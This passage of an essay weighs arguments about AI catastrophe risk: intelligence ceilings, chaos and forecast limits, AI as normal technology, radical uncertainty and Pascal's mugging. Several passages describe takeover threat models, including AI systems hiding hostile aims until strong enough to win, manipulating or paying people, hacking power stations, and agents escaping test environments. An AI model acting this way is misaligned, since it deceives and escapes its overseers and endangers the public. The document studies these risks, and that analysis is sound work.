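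Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on the copies having the same goals and acting together against people. Copies of one system would probably have similar goals, since they come from the same training. But different companies would run rival systems, and people could use some of them to watch the others. People also start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armed forces. Karnofsky answers that AI systems with hostile aims would have good reason to behave well until they were strong enough to win. In that case, people could discover the danger only after they had lost the chance to switch the systems off.

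None of this makes defeat by expert-level machines likely, but the near-ceiling view does not rule it out. The worked example assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe if the ceiling is near human level. If large numbers of fast copies raised that chance to 1 per cent, the overall risk would rise from 1.47 to 2.1 per cent, and a third of that risk would come from the case in which Chollet is right.

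## The view that greater intelligence would bring little extra power

Some critics accept that machines may become far more intelligent than people but expect little danger from it. They think intelligence much above the human level adds little in the tasks that confer power, such as forecasting, strategy and persuasion. On this view, a machine could be unbeatable at chess and brilliant at mathematics but hardly better than a capable politician at taking over a country.

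Hutter's definition of intelligence guarantees that more intelligence brings more success, so this view needs a narrower one. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes giving a definition like Hutter's and then realising that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Writers who doubt that greater intelligence would bring much more power usually define it as the ability to process information by calculating, finding patterns and drawing inferences. How much power that ability brings is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from task to task.

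### Small errors and long forecasts

The case is clearest for forecasting, because mathematics limits what any forecaster can predict. Heninger and Johnson base their argument on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The standard example is the weather, where every measurement of the atmosphere contains some error that grows over the period being forecast. After about ten days, they say, a simulation does worse than a guess based on historical averages.

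Better instruments make the initial error smaller, but it still grows exponentially. Each halving of the initial error therefore buys the same small amount of extra time:

length of useful forecast = D × log₂(E ÷ e)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and today's error is one thirty-second of the largest error that leaves the forecast useful. The error can double five times before the forecast becomes useless, which takes ten days. Measurements 1,000 times more precise would allow about ten more doublings, adding about 20 days.

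| Precision of the measurements | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days |
| 1,000 times better | About 30 days |
| 1 million times better | About 50 days |
| 1 billion times better | About 70 days |

Real weather forecasters would gain less than this, because very small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones.

Physics also sets a minimum error. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, and chaos can quickly amplify this atomic uncertainty to a visible scale. If each bounce in a pinball machine multiplies the error in the ball's position by ten, an error as wide as an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to a centimetre after eight bounces. Soon after that, even a perfect mind with the best possible instruments could only guess where the ball would go.

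Heninger and Johnson think intelligence would still be useful in a chaotic world. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next year can still say how often it rains in that month, and a superintelligence might be better than people at such statistics. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably, so nobody can forecast them reliably either. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to control a person precisely over a long period. They describe the questions about the brain as partly unsolved, and they have no doubt that many other tasks leave ample room to improve on human performance.

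The logarithmic limit on forecasting is a strong argument against the claim that a machine could foresee everything. But to show that greater intelligence would bring little extra power, Heninger and Johnson would also need to show that power depends on long forecasts.

### Steering without a long forecast

People already get by without such forecasts. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Heninger and Johnson replied that we deal with the weather largely by finding ways to handle whatever comes. A good pinball player likewise keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, without predicting the next twenty bounces.

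Feedback makes this possible. An error that doubles every two days grows by about 41 per cent in one day. If a controller checks the system daily and removes half of the error, what remains is 0.5 × 1.41, or about 71 per cent of the previous day's error. The error shrinks even though the system is chaotic and the controller never looks more than a day ahead. When someone balances a broom on their palm, its lean also grows exponentially, but a child can learn to keep the broom upright by watching it and moving their hand.

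A controller that reacts ten times as fast can manage a system that goes wrong ten times as fast. Chaos may therefore make long-range plans less valuable and quick reactions, one of the main advantages of machines, more valuable. Chaos can also make a system easier to steer, because a tiny push now has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to redirect a spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. But this method requires knowing what the push will do, so it is still subject to the limits of prediction.

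The same discussion produced two better points in defence of Heninger and Johnson. Control by feedback lasts only while the controller stays in contact, so a person manipulated by a machine might recover by spending time away from it. Other people are also trying to influence events, and someone who reacts quickly can cancel the effects of a clever plan with much less intelligence than it took to devise, unless the planner disables them first. Both points are reasons to doubt that a machine could succeed by setting off one perfect chain of events and waiting. They apply less to a machine that stays involved, as a system running part of a company or an army would.

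A further reply was that an AI could fall short of omniscience and still have room to surpass humans. The commenter imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking at 100 times human speed and equipped with robot bodies. This AI could not forecast the weather a year ahead, but eight billion ordinary people would hardly be a match for it.

### Advisers and chief executives

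The computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that this would let a machine take control of the world, because they expect AI's advantage to be much smaller in the work that leaders do.

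Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A bridge design or a piece of software serves a short-term goal, because others can judge it on its merits as soon as it exists. A plan to maximise a country's output over a generation serves a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the country has tried it. Large systems with many people become unpredictable after a while, even if they do not meet the strict mathematical definition of chaos. Beyond that point, a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far better than a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one.

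Barak and Edelman compare two companies, rather than machines and unaided people as most descriptions of an AI takeover do. One company has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have superb engineers, so the all-AI company wins only if its chief executive is much better. People would therefore lose control only if somebody built powerful AIs with long-term goals and those AIs were far more useful than AIs with short-term goals in several important fields.

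Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible directors would blindly trust an AI chief executive for years while it carried out a plan too elaborate for them to follow. They also doubt that such plans work well in an unpredictable world. If an AI adviser recommended selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the directors could follow its reasoning. An AI chief executive might instead propose something like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which makes sense only as part of an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

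Barak and Edelman add a reason why long-term planners may be hard to train. Suppose an AI learns only from a reward at the end of a task, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish about 35 per cent of its attempts at a ten-step task but only about 0.5 per cent at fifty steps, so on the longer task it rarely receives a reward to learn from. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and developers have since trained agents for much longer tasks than GPT-3 could manage. Those tasks still take only hours or days, which is far shorter than a strategy that takes ten years to produce results.

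Whether an ability serves short-term or long-term goals is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Barak and Edelman count hacking as short-term work at which AI will surpass people, and a machine that could break into most of the world's computers might be dangerous without any long-term planning. They answer that people could use AI tools to build software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Such software would help a great deal if it were in place before the attacks began.

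The contest between the two companies also leaves out speed. If the human chief executive needs a day for each decision and the AI needs a minute, the second company can try a plan, see it fail and try another while the first is still making one decision. The second company could therefore do better even if the AI were no better than the human at looking ahead.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI would need only one strategy that gave it a large advantage, whereas the essay would have to show that none exists. Suppose there are 20 possible strategies for gaining power, and each has a 90 per cent chance of giving a more intelligent player no advantage. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 20 strategies give no advantage is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But they are probably not independent. If unpredictability defeats clever plans in business, it may well defeat them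 in politics and war for the same reason, which would make it more likely that none of the strategies gives an advantage.

### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support their view with a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which matched Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests to the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
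|---|---|---|
| Head of a firm with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Head of a firm with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Head of a firm with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large firm scores higher than about 80 per cent of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88 per cent. Barak and Edelman add that large firms pay their heads so much that the firms would presumably hire more intelligent ones if it were worthwhile.

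The scores show that a person can lead a large firm without being exceptionally good at tests. They are weaker evidence about whether intelligence helps. The Swedish test has a maximum of 9, which is two standard deviations above the mean, so even a group of geniuses could not average the three standard deviations that Barak and Edelman have in mind. However, the heads of large firms average 6.7, so most of them are well below the maximum.

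We should also expect a modest average when a job requires many qualities at once. Suppose boards choose the best person in a thousand by adding up 16 independent and equally important qualities, such as energy, charm, patience and intelligence. The people they choose will average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, almost exactly the Swedish figure. Yet gaining a standard deviation in intelligence would raise someone's total as much as gaining one in charm. Medical schools, by contrast, select students largely by academic results, so doctors would have high intelligence scores even if the extra intelligence made no difference to their patients.

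Among the heads of firms, intelligence scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85, and earnings nearly triple. Education, family background or other factors may explain this, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence stopped mattering to leaders.

The most serious limitation is that everyone who took the test was human. Among postal workers who deliver on foot, walking speed may have little effect on how many letters each one delivers, but this doesn't show that a van would be no use, because a van is far faster than any of them. Similarly, we cannot infer from the Swedish scores what would happen if an agent's intelligence exceeded the best human's by more than the whole human range, or if someone could make a million copies of a good manager.

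### Intelligence and power

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the essay calls intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and replaces them with capability and power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and consider it the property that matters for AI's effects. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, people who fear superintelligence assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny this.

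Patel gives examples of the gap between intelligence and power. Physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and even the most ingenious mind would not have that authority. The business scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer goes further in a passage quoted in *Pfeffer on the limitations of intelligence as a path to power*. He thinks exceptional intelligence can lose people allies by making them arrogant and inclined to do everything alone.

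Pfeffer describes a human failing that a machine need not share. Patel's examples are better, but he also observes that intelligence has much larger effects on groups than on individuals. For example, Trevithick gained little from his engine, while a country with many people like him built a worldwide empire. If so, a large population of intelligent machines might become powerful even though a single one would not. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, which would still transfer much power to machines.

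*AI as Normal Technology* also argues, as Chollet does, that human ability depends on tools as well as brains, and it counts AI among those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that this is true by construction, because if AI is always compared with people who use AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people, and AI can never be judged more intelligent than they are.

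Chess gives reason to doubt that teams of people and computers will keep an advantage over computers alone. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. By about 2013, according to the critic, the person had nothing left to contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which matters more in chess than in most work. The critic replies that scientists' predictions of protein structures had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent, and that the scientists' problem was not a lack of speed.

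Such teams, like Chollet's external tools, also depend on the AI doing what people want. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which restated their essay five months after it was published, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI even if it has the wrong goals, and that this doesn't seem "particularly hard". The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in 2026 are evidence that it is harder than that, at least for companies that are rushing.

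Narayanan and Kapoor place most of the limits on AI's power outside AI itself. Before a new capability can affect society, companies have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and institutions have to change their rules, which may take decades. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. An AI cannot remove such obstacles by improving its own design, and each one gives people an opportunity to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that even an AI that improved itself would not become a superintelligence.

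Slow adoption is good evidence that AI's power will grow slowly as long as people decide where to use it. But slow institutions also defend themselves slowly, and a machine that breaks into a power station does not have to wait for the owners to adopt it. The critic adds that this slowness is a fact about institutions rather than AI, and is weak evidence about the situation fifty years from now.

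AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, predicts that AI will enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make any list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept this, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

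### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The second is that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interest. They believe people are already close to the "irreducible error" in both tasks, which is the error that remains even with the best method because the outcome is partly random.

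The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, illustrates this. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose the available evidence gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning. The best possible forecaster, however intelligent, says 70 per cent and has an expected score of 0.21. A good human forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent has one of 0.25. The good human forecaster has therefore already made three quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing.

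That limit depends on the available evidence. If a machine read every local newspaper and found good reason to raise its estimate to 95 per cent, its expected score would fall to about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data and training can reduce the irreducible error. They claim only that the computation is fairly simple, so a trained team with ordinary tools can extract nearly everything the data contain. This is plausible for national elections, where the evidence is a modest number of polls, but less obvious for a war or a coup, where the relevant facts may be scattered across millions of documents in dozens of languages.

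In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for the best possible Brier scores, so it would be strange if they had reached them. The restatement answers that the claim is about trained teams with tools, not human biology, and that nobody thinks a hunter-gatherer could forecast an election. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain why training and simple tools should have brought people so close to the limit. The 2026 critique doubts that anyone with only human understanding can tell how random the world really is. The LessWrong version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that published results are already falsifying both predictions.

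Even if the first prediction is right, a small advantage in forecasting can bring a large gain. Suppose the best forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, and bets a quarter of its money each time against people who give them 60 per cent and offer matching odds. After 100 bets, of which it typically wins 70, it has nearly nine times the money it started with, although its Brier score was better by only 0.01. In practice its opponents would notice and stop betting or change their forecasts, so the gain would not continue indefinitely. Still, the difference that matters might be much smaller than "meaningfully outperform" suggests.

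The second prediction concerns persuasion, a more direct route to power. Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence would help much here, and point out that an adult's greater intelligence is of limited use in persuading a child to give up a toy. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers thought the opposite, since ordinary people manipulate one another successfully all the time.

A machine could gain a good deal of power without being an exceptional persuader. It could pay people, so that helping it was in their interest, or deceive them into thinking it was. It could also make up for limited persuasiveness by approaching more people than any human manipulator has time for. If only one person in 10,000 would do something harmful when asked, a machine that talked to a million people would find about 100 of them.

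### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some writers have made a similar argument from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it gets bigger. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route that visits a set of cities and returns to the start, the amount grows exponentially. The best known method with a guaranteed running time takes roughly twice as long for each extra city, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time. If the problems that matter in the world are like this, a machine with 1,000 times our thinking power would solve problems only slightly bigger than the ones we already solve.

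The independent researcher Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the theorems apply only under conditions that the argument leaves out. They typically concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, but real problems are often easier and often don't need an exact answer. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, which would have been hopeless if every case were as hard as the worst. For a list of 1.9 million places around the world, Keld Helsgaun has found a route that is provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

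Branwen also argues that two agents can differ greatly in what they achieve even if problems get exponentially harder for both. One may have a better method or far more computing power, and a small advantage on each task can add up over thousands of tasks, as it does for the forecaster who keeps betting. An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. Breaking a modern cipher by trying every key would take longer than the age of the universe, and would probably be just as impractical for a superintelligence. Hackers usually steal the key or trick an employee into handing it over instead.

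These replies show that complexity is not a general reason to expect low returns to intelligence, but they do not establish that the returns are high. Some problems have no useful shortcut or approximation, so the computation needed to solve them still grows exponentially with their size. As with chaos, we have to ask of each task whether success depends on the part that is hard for everyone.

### How this view changes the expected cost

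The view that intelligence brings little power flattens the damage curve and leaves the credences in the worked example unchanged, unlike the near-ceiling view. Someone who holds it can learn that the ceiling is higher than anyone thought without becoming more worried.

The curve may also flatten gradually instead of being level. If harm rises with the logarithm of capability, as the length of a forecast does with precision, each tenfold increase in capability adds the same amount of harm. Uncertainty about how capable AI will become is then a reason for slightly less concern, as with the square-root curve.

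But how much power greater intelligence would bring is as uncertain as the ceiling, and the same argument from ignorance applies. In the worked example, the overall chance of catastrophe was 1.47 per cent, or 0.1 per cent if extra intelligence adds no danger. A person who is unsure whether it adds danger should give some weight to both figures.

| Credence that extra intelligence adds no danger | Overall chance of catastrophe |
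|---|---|
| 0% | 1.47% |
| 50% | 0.79% |
| 80% | 0.37% |
| 95% | 0.17% |

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of the flat curve should still estimate the risk at nearly four times the figure given by someone who is certain of it. To bring the estimate below 0.2 per cent, twice the flat-curve figure, they would need to be about 93 per cent sure. The arguments from chaos and complexity justify that much confidence about particular tasks, such as forecasting next year's weather, but not about every route to power at once. Barak and Edelman themselves expect machines to do very well at hacking, which is one of those routes.

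The chance of catastrophe could be high even if it does not depend on where the ceiling of intelligence is. If Karnofsky is right that large numbers of human-level machines would be dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent wherever the ceiling is, then the overall chance is also 1 per cent. People who hold this view could reasonably ignore the debate about the ceiling, but they would still have to decide what to do about human-level machines.

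## The view that uncertainty does not justify concern

The critics discussed so far dispute how high the ceiling is, or how much power a machine near it would have. Other critics take no position on those questions, but object to assigning probabilities to possibilities that nobody understands, or to basing decisions on their expected harm.

### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, compares AI with the printing press. The press made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and nobody who saw the first presses could have predicted either. Cowen thinks the long-term effects of AI are just as hard to foresee. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He considers human extinction a distant possibility, like every other future anyone can describe, and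 doesn't think it deserves special attention.

He also suggests why thoughtful people become pessimistic anyway. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. One sentence can describe AI killing everyone, but nobody can explain in detail how a society full of advanced AI would remain stable. People who keep arguing about the future may therefore grow more worried without learning anything.

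Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten (MR is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. Alexander was unsure what Cowen's best argument was, so he answered three versions of it.

Cowen might mean that new technologies almost never threaten humanity. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everyone. Alexander answers that about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has replaced a less intelligent one, which then died out. His count is loose, since a species can also disappear by evolving into its successor. But he is right that the first comparison suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100 per cent, and that Cowen gives no reason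 to prefer the first.

Perhaps Cowen means instead that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has about a 1 per cent chance. In reply, Alexander imagines a starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago, but thinking of more harmless explanations doesn't make an attack less likely.

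In the remaining version of this view, an unproven danger counts as no danger. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

All three replies are sound, but Cowen makes a better argument in a passage that Alexander does not quote. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because Americans' long period of stability is ending anyway, so a country that holds back AI will still face radical uncertainty and may get nothing in return. This version treats both choices as uncertain, so uncertainty cannot favour either, and it doesn't infer safety from uncertainty.

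Two uncertain choices can still differ in how dangerous they are, as when a patient decides whether to have an operation. Cowen himself compares the choices. He expects immense benefits from AI, thinks it could help against other threats to humanity and prolong American leadership, and doubts that countries could agree to slow it down. Someone who was consistently agnostic about the effects of a radical new technology would trust these predictions no more than predictions of disaster.

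Even if Cowen is right that every specific story about AI is improbable, the total risk could still be high, because many small risks can add up. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 30 independent ways, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent.

His warning about pessimistic arguments is harder to dismiss. If people can easily invent convincing stories of disaster whether or not there is any danger, a large number of such stories is weak evidence of danger. But someone who discounts the stories should return to the probability of disaster they assumed before hearing them, which need not be low.

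### Getting a probability out of ignorance

Alexander thinks that someone with no information about a statement, such as the meaningless "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. He reached his estimate of a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction by thinking about the subject.

A rule like this doesn't work for the ceiling of intelligence, because the answer depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose we know only that, on some measure, the ceiling is between 1 and 100 times the human level. The chance that it is more than 10 times the human level then depends on which quantity we spread the probability evenly over.

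| What the person spreads evenly | Chance that the ceiling is above 10 times the human level |
|---|---|
| The level itself, from 1 to 100 | 91% |
| The number of tenfold increases, from 0 to 2 | 50% |
| The human level as a share of the ceiling, from 1% to 100% | 9% |

Each method treats the possibilities evenly in a different way, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one method over another. Ignorance therefore can't support the second step of the argument from ignorance, that the probability of a high ceiling is not negligible. That step needs separate evidence, and the arguments about brains, computers and evolution provide some.

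People can also decline to choose a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to standard expected utility theory. Someone using them might say only that the chance is between 9 and 91 per cent. That range fits the lack of evidence better, but the danger remains, because even 9 per cent is a lot. To reject concern on these grounds, a critic would have to show that the range extends almost to zero and that it is reasonable to act on its lowest figure.

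### Estimates without a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to the estimates of extinction risk already in use. They describe the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and argue that none works for AI.

Most risk estimates come from counting similar cases. Insurers predict a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which records the insurer uses. There are no such records for extinction caused by AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

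A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. This works fairly well for purely physical systems, but the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a reliable theory of either.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record of past forecasts would prove too little to substitute for either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Such unlikely events barely affect either forecaster's average score. Using the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster is better. Using another measure, the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event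 impossible and is wrong, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who make these forecasts were unusually worried to begin with. Researchers often enter the field because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups concerned about human extinction. If election forecasters had a similar bias, comparing their forecasts with the results would soon reveal it, but forecasts of extinction cannot be checked this way.

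They conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it needs better grounds than a guess. They don't object to companies or private individuals using such forecasts, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their objection is therefore mainly to using the estimates to justify restrictive laws, and it leaves individuals free to be concerned.

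Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to make extinction more probable. That is also a forecast about extinction, and it has no better basis in past cases than the forecasts they reject. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that uncertainty is a problem for both sides, and asks how large the increase in extinction risk would be. The product manager also accuses them of describing the risk as negligible. This is unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor only say what governments should do if the risk is negligible.

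The Metaculus essay defends numerical forecasts because people can follow how they change. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were useful, but the forecasters had new evidence every week from troop movements and diplomatic statements, and there is no comparable evidence of how high the ceiling of intelligence is.

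A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to judge it. If a precaution is worth its cost only when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the reduction would be smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism most weakens precise comparisons, such as a claim that AI is five times as dangerous as pandemics. It gives much less reason to think that the danger is small.

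### Pascal's mugging

Expected-cost reasoning also has a problem with very small probabilities. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for £10 and promises to return tomorrow with something worth £10¹⁸. The passer-by thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. The promise then has an expected value of £1,000, so it seems the passer-by should pay. If the passer-by thinks the chance is even smaller, the stranger can promise more.

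The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss. Philosophers call this way of choosing fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines a fanatic as someone who thinks that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is a prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit.

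Critics see the same mistake in the case for worrying about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. That makes the loss so great that preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction was.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility can be led into gambles that will almost certainly ruin them. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in 1714. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends a similar rule because we can learn so little about very small probabilities from our evidence. If a stranger promises us £10¹⁸, no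 observation would show whether the chance that he is telling the truth is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁸, although the expected value is £1,000 in the first case and £1 in the second.

Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the largest prize is $998, there are 1,000 equally likely results, only one of which loses money, and the average payout is $498.50. But each result has a chance of just 1 in 1,000, so someone who ignored every possibility below 1 in 100 would ignore all of them and see no reason to play. Pruss concludes that the rule needs amending. The game also shows why it would be a mistake to dismiss AI scenarios one by one because each is unlikely.

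In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of weighing small chances of enormous gains has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose that someone is certain to receive a good outcome and may exchange it for a 99 per cent chance of something vastly better. That looks like a good trade, but the offer is then repeated, and each trade reduces the remaining chance by another 1 per cent. Someone who accepts 2,000 such trades has given up a certainty for a chance of about two in a billion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. To avoid this, the person would have to refuse some trade, and so turn down an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, which they call timidity. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point.

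### How small the probabilities are

This matters for AI only if the chance of catastrophe is tiny. The most detailed figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

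| Group | Lower quarter of answers ends at | Median | Upper quarter of answers starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked a much larger number of AI researchers how likely extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was. Among the 2,778 who answered, the median estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this survey, because people who were already worried may have been more likely to reply. Both sets of figures are also several years old, and AI has become much more capable since.

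The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260. Philosophers don't agree on how small a probability has to be before people may ignore it, but the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. The passer-by's 10⁻¹⁵ is a hundred billion times smaller than that. If these estimates are even roughly right, the danger from AI is more like an ordinary serious risk than like the passer-by's promise. The argument also doesn't depend on infinite stakes, since the worked example gave an expected loss of 118 million lives while counting only people alive today.

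The objection could still succeed if the experts' figures are far too high. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that people wrongly assume an unprecedented catastrophe must have at least a 1 per cent chance. The chance that 20 coins all land on heads is less than one in a million, and with 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. According to the essay, probabilities in large systems are likewise often close to 0 or 1. It adds that past industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence.

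A probability can be lower than 1 per cent. But the coin calculation depends on the tosses being independent, and the obstacles to an AI catastrophe may not be. If one safeguard fails because nobody understands how the machine works, the others may fail for the same reason. The claim that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1 supports the opposite conclusion equally well until someone shows which of the two applies to AI.

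Individuals do face very small probabilities when deciding what to do, because one researcher or donor might lower the chance of catastrophe by only one in a hundred million, even if that chance is 3 per cent. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice at all for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Someone could therefore agree that society should take the risk seriously and still doubt that the risk should determine their own career. Governments and AI companies are in a different position because their decisions could change the risk by much more.

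### The burden of proof

Critics sometimes object that nobody has shown that intelligence has a high ceiling, and that failing to rule one out is not evidence for it. This is nearly always correct. Suppose that someone starts with a credence of 10 per cent in a ceiling far above the human level, and that researchers then look for a limit near the human level and don't find one. If the chance of finding nothing was 90 per cent given a high ceiling, and 80 per cent given a near one because such limits are hard to detect, the credence rises only to 11 per cent.

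The argument from ignorance still holds despite this objection if the original 10 per cent was reasonable. Its defenders have to justify that figure, and they cannot do that by pointing out that nobody has refuted it. The same applies to people who say the ceiling is low.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, makes a similar point about hostile machines. According to Agar, Bostrom imagines a hostile superintelligence and shows how it could escape every restraint, but this supports only the conditional claim that if a superintelligence wanted to exterminate humanity, people probably could not stop it. Agar argues that this gives no reason to expect AI research to produce a machine that wants to do so.

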